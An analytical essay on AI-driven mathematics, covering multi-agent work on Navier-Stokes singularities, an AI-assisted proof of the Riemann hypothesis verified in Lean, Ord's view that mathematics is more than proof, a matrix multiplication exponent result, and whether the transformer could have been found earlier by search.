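Patel compared the 130 billion tokens to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years, which is about 270 tokens a minute if a working year is 2,000 hours. The comparison gives a sense of how much text the agents wrote, but not how much useful thinking they did, because the count would include the work of all hundred agents if a hundred explored the same dead end.

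Communication can reduce that waste. Suppose a proof needs three steps, each building on the last, and an agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next step in a day. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing in three days. With 30 agents that never communicate, the chance that at least one finishes is about 3 per cent. If all 30 share each step as soon as one of them finds it, the chance is about 88 per cent. But the agents have to be able to recognise a correct step, or they will build on each other's mistakes.

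Smaller experiments are consistent with this. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared their work through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team did as well as four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. In another task, agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution. However, independent agents could do better when computing was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

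It is less clear how much the team of 10,000 contributed to the Navier-Stokes proof. Brown told Patel that there was not yet good science on teams of this size. According to 许's Chinese summary of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown gave the use of many agents at most 10 per cent of the credit and mainly credited a very strong general model. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. If Brown and Naam are right, the result is better evidence of how good the model had become than of the value of running thousands of copies. That would be better for Patel's argument, because a stronger model can also be used on tasks that are hard to divide.

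### What the 88 hours cover

The 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents to the finished argument. They must include much of the work on the Euler equations, since 50 hours followed by a separate 88 would not fit between 1 and 5 September. They exclude the 17 hours spent on the Lean version and the time spent training the model.

The number of hours also doesn't measure cost, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The system used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried, so more than half went to problems other than Navier-Stokes. The effort solved one of the six Millennium problems then open. The other five did not get a full attempt, because the staff moved agents away from them once Navier-Stokes looked promising.

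The largest omission is earlier human work. The Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier-Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blow-up for the Euler equations in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Most researchers then adopted their method, which relies on computer simulation. Córdoba and his student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead built singularities by hand, as a sum of infinitely many layers.

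Tao (2026) explains the idea in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Each layer adds a finer and faster ripple to the flow and requires only a small change in the force. Suppose the layers add 1, 2, 4 and so on to the speed, but 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on to the force. The speed then becomes infinite while the force never exceeds 1.12. But this small force may not be smooth. If each layer's ripples are 100 times finer than the last, its contribution to the force is ten times smaller but ten times steeper. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force.

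Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this programme using several AI models. Late on 7 September they announced blow-ups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two simpler systems. That night, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that it looked very feasible to extend these results to Navier-Stokes in the near future. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof also relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story.

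The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's products for their work. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have benefited from their drafts. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. It also says that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result, unlike theirs, needs no outside force.

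The 88 hours are therefore a good measure of how quickly a strong model with a lot of computing power can finish a line of research that people have already brought close to success, but not of how long AI would have taken to get there from Leray's work of 1934. AI research also has a large literature full of half-finished ideas, so this is less of a problem for Patel's analogy than it might seem. A bigger difference between the two fields is the time that experiments take. As Brown told Patel, progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, while AI researchers also have to train models and wait for the results.

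### Navier-Stokes without a force

OpenAI's result left statement A open. The fluid in that result starts at rest and would never move without the outside force, so the result did not show whether a flow with no outside force always stays smooth.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that solutions to the unforced Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity. Tao (2026) describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, along with a proof for the Euler equations that Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu. Both proofs involved a great deal of AI assistance, and both have Lean versions.

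| Equations | Outside force | Announced (2026) | By |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euler | Smooth | 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster |
| Euler | None | 8 September | OpenAI |
| Navier-Stokes | Smooth | 8 September | OpenAI |
| Euler | None | November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu |
| Navier-Stokes | None | November | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the new Navier-Stokes result is stronger than OpenAI's. The new result disproves statement A and also implies statement C, because a force of zero is smooth.

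Alpöge and Buckmaster's method is also different. They used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. In the earlier example of the whirl, each halving of the width takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first takes one second, infinitely many halvings take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed is infinite. Tao calls this method one of the expected routes to the result. He says the paper is technically readable but still needs work to become a properly written proof.

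### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, a week after Patel's essay, Alpöge also announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it places all the function's zeros, apart from a simple set called the trivial zeros, on a single line in the complex plane. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, or 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error there must be less than about 550, and it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of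 related functions, which describe how primes are distributed among, say, numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis. He did not use a team of thousands that started from a problem statement. By his account, he chose the direction, which was to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a similar problem in finite number systems. Claude then found steps in areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. The main work took about six weeks.

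The proof had no accompanying paper, only a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026) describes four checks he ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, reran the whole proof through Lean's kernel (the small core program that checks each step), and used a second, independently written kernel in case Lean's own had a bug. The proof had passed all four checks by 21 November, and the 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November passed on six different kernels. People then had to check only the statements of the five theorems, a very small part of the archive.

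Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Pagel writes that no human has read the 17 million lines, and that Alpöge estimates a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. Rubinstein worked with three AI models to produce a 265-page guide within two days, but it relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

The Riemann hypothesis has an advantage over OpenAI's collections of solved problems as a test of the trend in Patel's essay, because earlier attempts to solve it with AI had failed. In August Anthropic asked Claude to resolve it, and Claude produced only a related result. In September OpenAI tried it along with other Millennium problems. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called the most important result in analytic number theory for a century. Ball (2026) reported this in *Will AI kill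 off the mathematician?* on 11 November and noted that the full hypothesis was still open, nine days before it was resolved.

Selection bias cannot explain the progress, because nobody picked this problem after seeing AI solve it. But better models were probably not the only cause. Alpöge had recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's argument in one of OpenAI's results, and he brought his own expertise to the problem. The sequence supports Patel's claim that AI is improving very quickly at well-scoped mathematics, but part of the improvement came from people and companies building on each other's work.

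In both cases, people had stated the target precisely long before any AI system worked on it. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Fefferman's four statements date from 2000. Fefferman's statements also include conditions that exclude worthless answers. Without the requirement of finite energy, for example, a fluid filling all of space could accelerate as a single block until its speed became infinite. With the right pressure, this motion satisfies the equations without an outside force, but it reveals nothing about how fluids behave. Ten thousand agents looking for any blow-up would probably find that one first. An AI company that asks its agents for a better training recipe has to think of the equivalent conditions itself.

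## Toby Ord's objection that mathematics is more than proof

Finding a problem worth solving is also mathematical work, and Toby Ord considers it deeper than proof. In his essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (23 August 2026), he argues that human mathematicians would still have important work even if AI proved theorems far better than they can and at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### What remains after proof

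Ord describes the automation of mathematics as a process that began more than a century ago. Calculators and computers first took over numerical calculation, on which eminent mathematicians had once spent something like half their working lives. Then, over the last 40 years, programs like Mathematica and Maple largely automated symbolic manipulation, such as solving an equation for *x* or finding an integral. Hardly anyone regretted either change. AI is now automating proof, which still leaves at least the work of choosing questions and opening new fields.

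Choosing questions is hard because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. If mathematicians write with 50 symbols and a line holds 80 of them, there are about 10<sup>136</sup> possible lines. A machine that settled a million lines a second for 100 trillion years would get through about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, too few to cover even the possible lines of 17 symbols. Most of these lines are gibberish, but the number of meaningful ones also grows exponentially. Ord adds that a second machine for identifying interesting statements would not help, since it would have to read them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while generating at most a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

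He also gives a rough measure of how much of a theorem is already in the question. A yes/no question contains all but one bit of the information in the statement that answers it, so if a theorem takes 1,000 bits to state, the person who posed the conjecture supplied 999 of them. This measures only the statement, and a short proof can be harder to find than a long question, but it does show how much a mathematician provides by posing a conjecture.

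New fields matter even more to Ord, because they make new questions possible. Before the 17th century nobody could ask about the variance of a distribution, because probability theory did not exist. In the 19th century mathematicians began to study higher dimensions, curved spaces and fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures drawn in the sand, yet people took two thousand years to think of them. Technical knowledge is what a language model has most of, but a lack of it can't have caused the delay.

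Ord attributes the lack of progress here to how models are trained. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a way to check answers, and nobody has a way to check the quality of a question. There are no good benchmarks or training data for it either. Ord finds it hard to see why models would be able to ask good questions, unless they picked this up while reading mathematics or learning to prove things. But he says there is very little evidence either way, and that AI may acquire these abilities very soon. He concludes only that automating proof would not by itself be the end of mathematics.

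### A century to recognise a good idea

Patel had raised a similar difficulty before he wrote his essay. In *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, he suggested that it could take a hundred years to verify that a concept such as group theory was worth inventing. Sanderson agreed and described how it happened.

Group theory, the study of symmetry, grew out of the search for a formula for solving equations of degree five. Mathematicians already had formulas for degrees two, three and four. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that these formulas depended on what happens when the solutions swap places. There are 24 ways to rearrange the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, but the expression *ab* + *cd* takes only three values: *ab* + *cd*, *ac* + *bd* and *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians can therefore reduce an equation of degree four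 to one of degree three. With five letters, the same method would need an expression that takes three or four values, and there isn't one.

Lagrange's observation left open whether another method might work. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then tried to describe the symmetries behind all such equations, but the academy in Paris rejected his work, which was incomplete and hard to follow, and he died in a duel in 1832. Joseph Liouville published Galois's notes in 1846, and Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory in 1870, a century after Lagrange. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann did not use groups to predict quarks until the 1960s.

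A reward for settling the original question would have gone to Abel. Lagrange had no result to check, and Galois had an unfinished argument about a problem that Abel had already solved. Lean would not have changed this, because it can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition will be useful.

Sanderson suggested that models might instead be rewarded for concepts that explain a lot for their size. Someone could calculate such a score at once rather than after a century, though Sanderson did not think it would be easy to design. The score would also have to be high for an idea as unfinished as Galois's was. Patel expected somebody to find a way to train models for this, but thought it would have to differ from current methods.

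### What Patel's reply concedes

Ord could accept the first part of Patel's reply, that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without asking deep questions or founding fields, and keep his view of mathematics. He had already allowed for the complete automation of proof in his essay, published about two weeks before OpenAI's system solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Patel also writes as if AI systems lack these abilities, which is slightly stronger than Ord's report of very little evidence that they have them. If the systems do have some of this ability and nobody has measured it, their success is weaker evidence of how far AI can get without it. That would hardly weaken Patel's forecast, though, since such systems would be closer to doing all of a researcher's job.

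The reply also concedes that the analogy is partial. AI has automated one kind of mathematical work, on problems that people chose. By analogy, AI should soon be able to carry out AI research tasks that someone else has specified. But Patel predicts AI as good as the best human researchers, whose job includes choosing the tasks.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not close this gap. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, recorded before the proof, Sanderson said AI might find one by connecting two known fields, building a new theory, or working through an enormously long argument. He thought a system able to build the right new theory would probably transform much else besides mathematics. Alpöge and Claude adapted Stepanov's existing argument and produced 17 million lines of Lean, which looks like a mixture of the first and third of these approaches.

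However, proving theorems and asking questions overlap. A long proof needs intermediate results, and choosing them is a modest form of asking questions. These choices can be checked, because a badly chosen result will not help finish the proof. Patel suggested to Sanderson that mathematicians invent general concepts partly because they need them to solve hard problems. If so, models might learn to invent some such concepts through training on proofs alone, which is one of the possibilities Ord leaves open.

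In a result from November, an OpenAI model working towards a theorem about multiplying matrices proved a lower bound on the work needed to tell whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all earlier bounds of this kind for Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations) had grown only in proportion to the input. The new one grows faster, which settled a question from the 1970s. OpenAI had not noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication. The model found an important statement because it needed it for another proof, but it may still lack the ability to recognise that importance, which in this case took people who knew the field.

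### Two standards of success

Patel also replies that mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies want recipes that work. Many mathematicians would agree with his description of mathematics. Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, distinguishes a project's explicit goal, such as proving a conjecture, from its implicit goals, such as learning how the proof connects to earlier work, what questions follow from it, and whether its techniques are useful elsewhere. Nobody used to list the implicit goals, because people who proved the conjecture tended to achieve them along the way, but AI systems do not necessarily do so.

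The subject came up repeatedly in the summer of 2026. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao urged mathematicians to ask what their field's goals and values are, according to Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a public lecture at the congress, assumes that AI will be able to do research-level work and discusses what mathematical research would then be for. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, argues that AI's success at proving theorems has obscured what else it could do for mathematics. Sanderson told Patel that many mathematicians are not trying to solve any particular problem. Those in the Langlands programme, for example, look for connections between distant fields, expecting that solutions to big problems will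 follow.

OpenAI's theorem about matrix multiplication shows how much the two standards of success can differ. A matrix is a table of numbers. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, so matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in AI training. The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, and the usual method takes *n* multiplications for each, or *n*<sup>3</sup> in total.

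For two-by-two matrices, that is eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, reportedly while trying to prove that nobody could use fewer than eight (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The same method works on larger matrices divided into blocks. Each time *n* doubles, the number of multiplications rises by a factor of seven instead of eight, so it grows like *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. Researchers had lowered the best known value to about 2.37, and many expected the true one to be 2. It can't be less, because the product has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta he wanted it to be 2 because that would be beautiful.

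In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and on 24 November it released a second proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the second proof works by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, until they fell below the lower bound for that problem. The Lean proof of the exponent has since passed two separate kernels in an independent rebuild (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

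The differences between these exponents look enormous for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. The table ignores constant factors.

| Method or limit | Exponent | Operations for *n* = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | About 170 billion |
| Best known before OpenAI's results | 2.37 | About 3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Value many researchers expected | 2 | 100 million |

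By the table's figures, the new exponent cuts the work to a third of what the previous record required and a thousandth of what the usual method requires. That doesn't mean that any training run will get faster, mainly because the table leaves out constants. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) turned OpenAI's October result into an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be as close to 9/4 as the user likes. He calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

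Suppose a method needs *C* × *n*<sup>2.25</sup> operations. This is fewer than *n*<sup>3</sup> only when *n*<sup>0.75</sup> is larger than *C*. If *C* is 1,000, the two methods need the same number of operations at *n* = 10,000, so the thousandfold saving disappears. If *C* is a million, they need the same number at *n* = 100 million. A single matrix of that size has 10<sup>16</sup> entries, which would take up 20 petabytes at two bytes each.

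Even if the constant were modest, other obstacles would remain. The exponent depends only on the number of multiplications, but a chip also has to do additions, and Strassen's trick needs 18 of them where the usual method needs four. Chips also spend time moving numbers to and from memory, and manufacturers design AI chips around the regular pattern of the usual method. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas AI training uses heavily rounded numbers, and long chains of additions and subtractions can magnify the rounding errors. The November proof also establishes a limit, so it rules out faster methods without supplying one. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) notes that the result will not directly speed up existing GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use.

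The theorem is a major achievement in mathematics, giving a surprising answer to a question that had been open for more than fifty years. But it has almost no immediate value to a company that wants cheaper training. An engineer who made the usual method 5 per cent faster on existing chips could, without proving anything, save about $10 million on a $200 million training run that consisted almost entirely of matrix multiplication. The company could check the improvement by timing the new code and confirming that its outputs still matched.

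This supports Patel's claim that AI companies can use results that add nothing to theory. It also shows that AI can prove a major theorem about the central operation in AI training without advancing AI research. Patel's argument works only if the skills that produced the theorem carry over to work such as the engineer's, and counting solved mathematical problems can't show whether they do.

### How much theory deep learning has needed

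Patel gives no source for his claim that deep learning has needed little new theory, but much of the field's history supports it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer without deriving it from a theory of language. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, spread quickly after 2015 because it worked, and researchers later disputed the original explanation for its success.

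Where theory did help, it was often simple. If each layer of a network makes the signals 10 per cent larger, 100 layers make them almost 14,000 times larger. If each layer makes them 10 per cent smaller, almost nothing is left. A short probability calculation gives the size of initial random weights that prevents both problems. A more ambitious mathematical theory, of very wide networks, helps engineers choose settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, which would be very expensive to tune directly.

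Patel's claim is about new theory, which deep learning could do without partly because mathematicians had already invented what it needed, in some cases centuries earlier. Training uses calculus to work out how each weight affects the error, probability theory to express the model's predictions, and information theory to define held-out loss. All three are on Ord's list of great new fields.

Ord also thinks that proving theorems within a field runs into diminishing returns after the first few decades. If the same is true of improving recipes in AI, fifteen years of good progress are too few to show it. Automated researchers who did decades of work in a year would reach diminishing returns sooner, and would then need a different kind of idea to continue. Patel's evidence shows that AI research has made a lot of progress without new theory, which makes rapid progress in the near future more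 plausible, but it is weaker evidence that progress will continue to superintelligence.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Ord compares asking good mathematical questions to forming hypotheses in science, and AI researchers similarly have to choose which ideas to test. Thirty yes/no decisions about a training recipe give more than a billion possible recipes, and no company can train a billion models. So researchers need what they call taste, the ability to tell which directions are promising. Noam Brown thinks current models lack it, according to *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Web Directions' summary of a podcast interview with him.

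Taste in AI research should still be easier to train than taste in mathematics, for two reasons. The first is that the goal in AI research is usually known. Under Ord's measure, a question that asks for an object rather than a yes or no contains the information in the final statement minus the information needed to describe the object. "Which training recipe reaches this held-out loss for half the cost?" is a short question, but its answer might take thousands of lines of code. Most of the information is therefore in the answer, which AI can search for, whereas a mathematical conjecture contains almost all of the information before anyone starts the proof.

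The other reason is that the results of AI experiments arrive within hours or months. A company can show a model each change it tried in past experiments, ask it to predict the effect, and check the prediction against the recorded result. In 1832, nobody could have trained a model this way to recognize the value of Galois's notes, because the results that showed their value came much later.

Even moderately good taste would help a lot. Suppose researchers have 1,000 ideas, of which ten would work, and have the computing power to test only 50. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 0.5 that work. If a model picks 50 ideas of which one in ten works, they will find five. Finding five by chance would take 500 tests on average, so the model's judgement helps as much as having ten times the computing power.

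This kind of training is limited because most experiments use small models, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The records also contain only experiments that somebody thought to run, so they are better for learning to judge variations on known ideas than for learning to find new directions.

In AI research, the closest equivalent to asking Ord's good questions is deciding what to pursue and how to measure it. As Cindy Wu objected to Patel, a company that wants models to learn on the job has to decide what would count as success before it can compare recipes. AI research needs fewer such decisions than mathematics does, because one good measure can guide thousands of experiments. But companies value their best researchers partly for making these decisions well, and Patel expects AI to match those researchers within a couple of years.

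## Whether the transformer could have been invented earlier

Patel's main evidence that AI research rewards persistence is Sholto Douglas's claim that people could have invented the transformer about two years before researchers at Google published it in June 2017. Douglas was scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He never finished his blog post making the case, so Patel relies on a conversation with him, but papers from the period give enough dates and figures to test the claim.

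### From recurrence to attention

Before 2017 most of the best translation systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. Each update depends on the previous one, so a computer can't start the fiftieth until it has finished the first 49. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the same restriction applies in reverse when the network calculates how to adjust its weights, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. GPUs are fast because they do thousands of calculations in parallel, and recurrence leaves much of that capacity idle. Developers could process many sentences at once, but with long texts they ran out of memory.

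Recurrent networks also tend to lose information over long distances. If each update preserved 95 per cent of the summary's information about the first word, only 8 per cent would remain after 49 updates.

Attention instead connects every word directly to every other. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would help interpret the word, the key represents the kind of information the word can supply, and the value is that information. The network compares one word's query with another word's key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, which gives a score. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the whole calculation as

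Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*)*V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Softmax produces the weights by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Take the phrase "river bank flooded", and suppose that each value is a single number for how strongly a word suggests water. The network compares the query for "bank" with all three keys and gets these results:

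| Word | Score | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| bank | 1 | 0.24 | 4 |
| flooded | 0 | 0.09 | 8 |

The weighted average is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.09 × 8, or about 8.4. The original value for "bank", 4, only weakly suggested water, but the new one clearly indicates a riverbank. The network can calculate the averages for "river", "bank" and "flooded" at the same time, because none depends on the others.

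The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. This hardly matters for sentences. For 50 words, each represented by 512 numbers, an attention layer needs roughly 50² × 512 operations, or 1.3 million, while a recurrent layer needs 50 × 512², or 13 million. At 5,000 words, attention would need about ten times as many operations as recurrence, though a GPU could still do them in parallel.

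### What existed before 2017

Other researchers had already published most of the transformer's main ingredients:

- Attention for translation, September 2014. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave a recurrent translator access to every word of the original sentence, so that it no longer relied on one summary.
- Residual connections, December 2015. Kaiming He and three colleagues, who worked on image recognition, made each layer add its result to its input instead of replacing it. This lets signals pass through many layers without fading.
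- Attention without recurrence, June 2016. Ankur Parikh and three colleagues used it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
- Layer normalization, July 2016. Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton rescaled the signals inside a network separately for each example. The older batch normalization uses averages over many examples, which works less well for sentences of different lengths.

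Vaswani and colleagues combined these into a complete translation system without recurrence. They placed simple layers between the attention layers to process each word separately. They also made three additions of their own.

The first was to divide the scores by √*d*. With 64 entries in each key, unscaled scores are typically about eight times too large. In the example they would be 16, 8 and 0, and "river" would get more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Small changes to the scores would then barely change the output, leaving little information for training to use in adjusting them. The second addition was to run eight smaller attention calculations, or heads, side by side, because a single average mixes the different reasons one word may matter to another. The third was a pattern of sine waves that marks each word's position. Without it, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man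 bites dog" as the same set of words.

The team tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in human translations. The large version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points higher than any earlier system. It scored 41.8 on English-to-French (41.0 in one passage of the paper) after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs. A smaller version trained in 12 hours.

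The main rivals included Google's own recurrent system and a convolutional network, in which each layer combines a word with its near neighbours.

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Operations to train (German) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's recurrent system, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Convolutional network, 2017 | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Best earlier single model, 2017 | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
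| Best earlier ensemble, 2017 | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Nine years after the transformer was introduced, Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) still treats it as an open question why attention is the key to processing language at scale. This fits Patel's point that deep learning has needed little theory.

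### What a searcher in 2015 would have had to try

Two years before the transformer paper, neither residual connections nor layer normalization had appeared. The last of the four ingredients became public in July 2016, so a searcher that only combined published methods could have produced the transformer at most eleven months earlier. To produce it two years earlier, the searcher would also have had to invent the missing ingredients or do without them.

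That is a modest requirement, since a residual connection is a single addition and rough substitutes for both ingredients existed by mid-2015. Researchers had also come close to the central idea. The end-to-end memory networks of that year applied attention to stored text repeatedly, instead of processing it word by word, and did well at simple question answering and predicting text. Patel adds that many researchers already saw attention as a way to make training more parallel.

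The size of the search depends on what the searcher would have thought worth varying. Suppose it had drawn up this list:

- recurrence, convolution or attention as the main operation (3 options)
- residual connections or none (2)
- batch normalization, layer normalization or neither (3)
- scaled or unscaled scores (2)
- one head or several (2)
- no position signal, a fixed one or a learned one (3)
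- separate layers for each word or none (2)
- a learning rate that starts low and rises, or one that starts high (2)

That makes 864 combinations. The transformer paper's speed estimates for older GPUs imply that eight K40s, which date from 2013, would have trained the smaller transformer in about 31 hours. If every trial took that long, all 864 would have taken about three years on one eight-GPU machine, or a little over five weeks on 30 of them. The total comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than three times what each of the most compute-intensive French ensembles of 2016 and 2017 used, and a large company could easily have afforded it.

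But the list contains only choices that turned out to matter. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other plausible ideas, and no way to know which to leave out. A list of twenty yes/no choices has about a million combinations, which the same 30 machines would have needed more than a century to test, compared with five weeks for the short list. Gowers measures difficulty by how many bits of hints an expert would need, which is about ten for the short list and twenty for the longer one.

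A good searcher could have started from a promising design and changed one feature at a time instead of trying everything. Vaswani and colleagues did this with the finished transformer, and most changes did only modest damage. Using one head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU points. Leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorize its examples, lowered it by 1.2. Learned position signals did almost exactly as well as sine waves. The searcher therefore didn't have to find the exact published design, since many nearby designs would have worked.

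The experiments provide less evidence about how to reach that neighbourhood. The team did not report the effect of removing residual connections, normalization or the position signal. Deep networks can fail to train when a feature of this kind is missing. A searcher who removed recurrence before adding the features that make deep attention networks trainable might have got a terrible score and concluded that recurrence was essential.

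### Whether anyone would have recognized the winner

In 2015, the searcher would have had a verifiable proxy of the kind Patel's fourth premise requires. The German and French translation tasks date from 2014, their training data was public, and a computer can calculate BLEU in moments.

The result of that test would have depended on the details of the version tried. On German, the smaller transformer beat the best earlier single model by 1.3 points. In the team's experiments, cutting its six layers to two lowered its score by 2.1 points, which would probably have erased that lead. Using a single head and no dropout together might also have erased it. The searcher would have faced weaker competition in 2015, since all the earlier systems in the table date from 2016 or 2017, but it would still have needed a reasonably well-tuned version to see that it had found something.

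On French translation, the smaller transformer scored lower than every earlier system in the table, although it used only about a thirty-sixth of the computing power of the best single model among them. At parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, the transformer scored 91.3 when it had only 40,000 example sentences to learn from, while the best earlier system trained on the same data scored 91.7. A searcher who ranked designs by a single score on either task could have discarded the transformer.

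A better method is to train each design at several sizes and see how quickly it improves. In *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party*, a set of notes on a conversation about why deep learning took people by surprise, one speaker suggests that researchers could have used such curves to make the case for deep learning decades earlier, by measuring results from a million operations up to a billion and extrapolating. This would have taken little extra computing power. If each size uses a tenth of the computing power of the next, three smaller versions together use only about 11 per cent as much as the largest.

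Even so, experiments with small models can miss the improvements that matter most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that better model designs have helped mainly by making larger amounts of computing power usable, rather than by getting better results from the same amount. The transformer is a clear example. Removing the word-by-word bottleneck helps a company with thousands of GPUs far more than a researcher with eight, and BLEU scores did not show how useful the design would be outside translation.

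### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 using an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told different groups different endings, and each group rated its ending as more likely than people who were told no ending did.

Hindsight makes inventions look especially obvious, because the finished design shows which old ideas to pick out. *You could have invented transformers from memory* (Wang, 2026) presents every layer of a transformer as a store of memories. This may be an excellent way to understand the design, but Wang published the derivation nine years after the transformer and, like Douglas, already knew what the finished design was.

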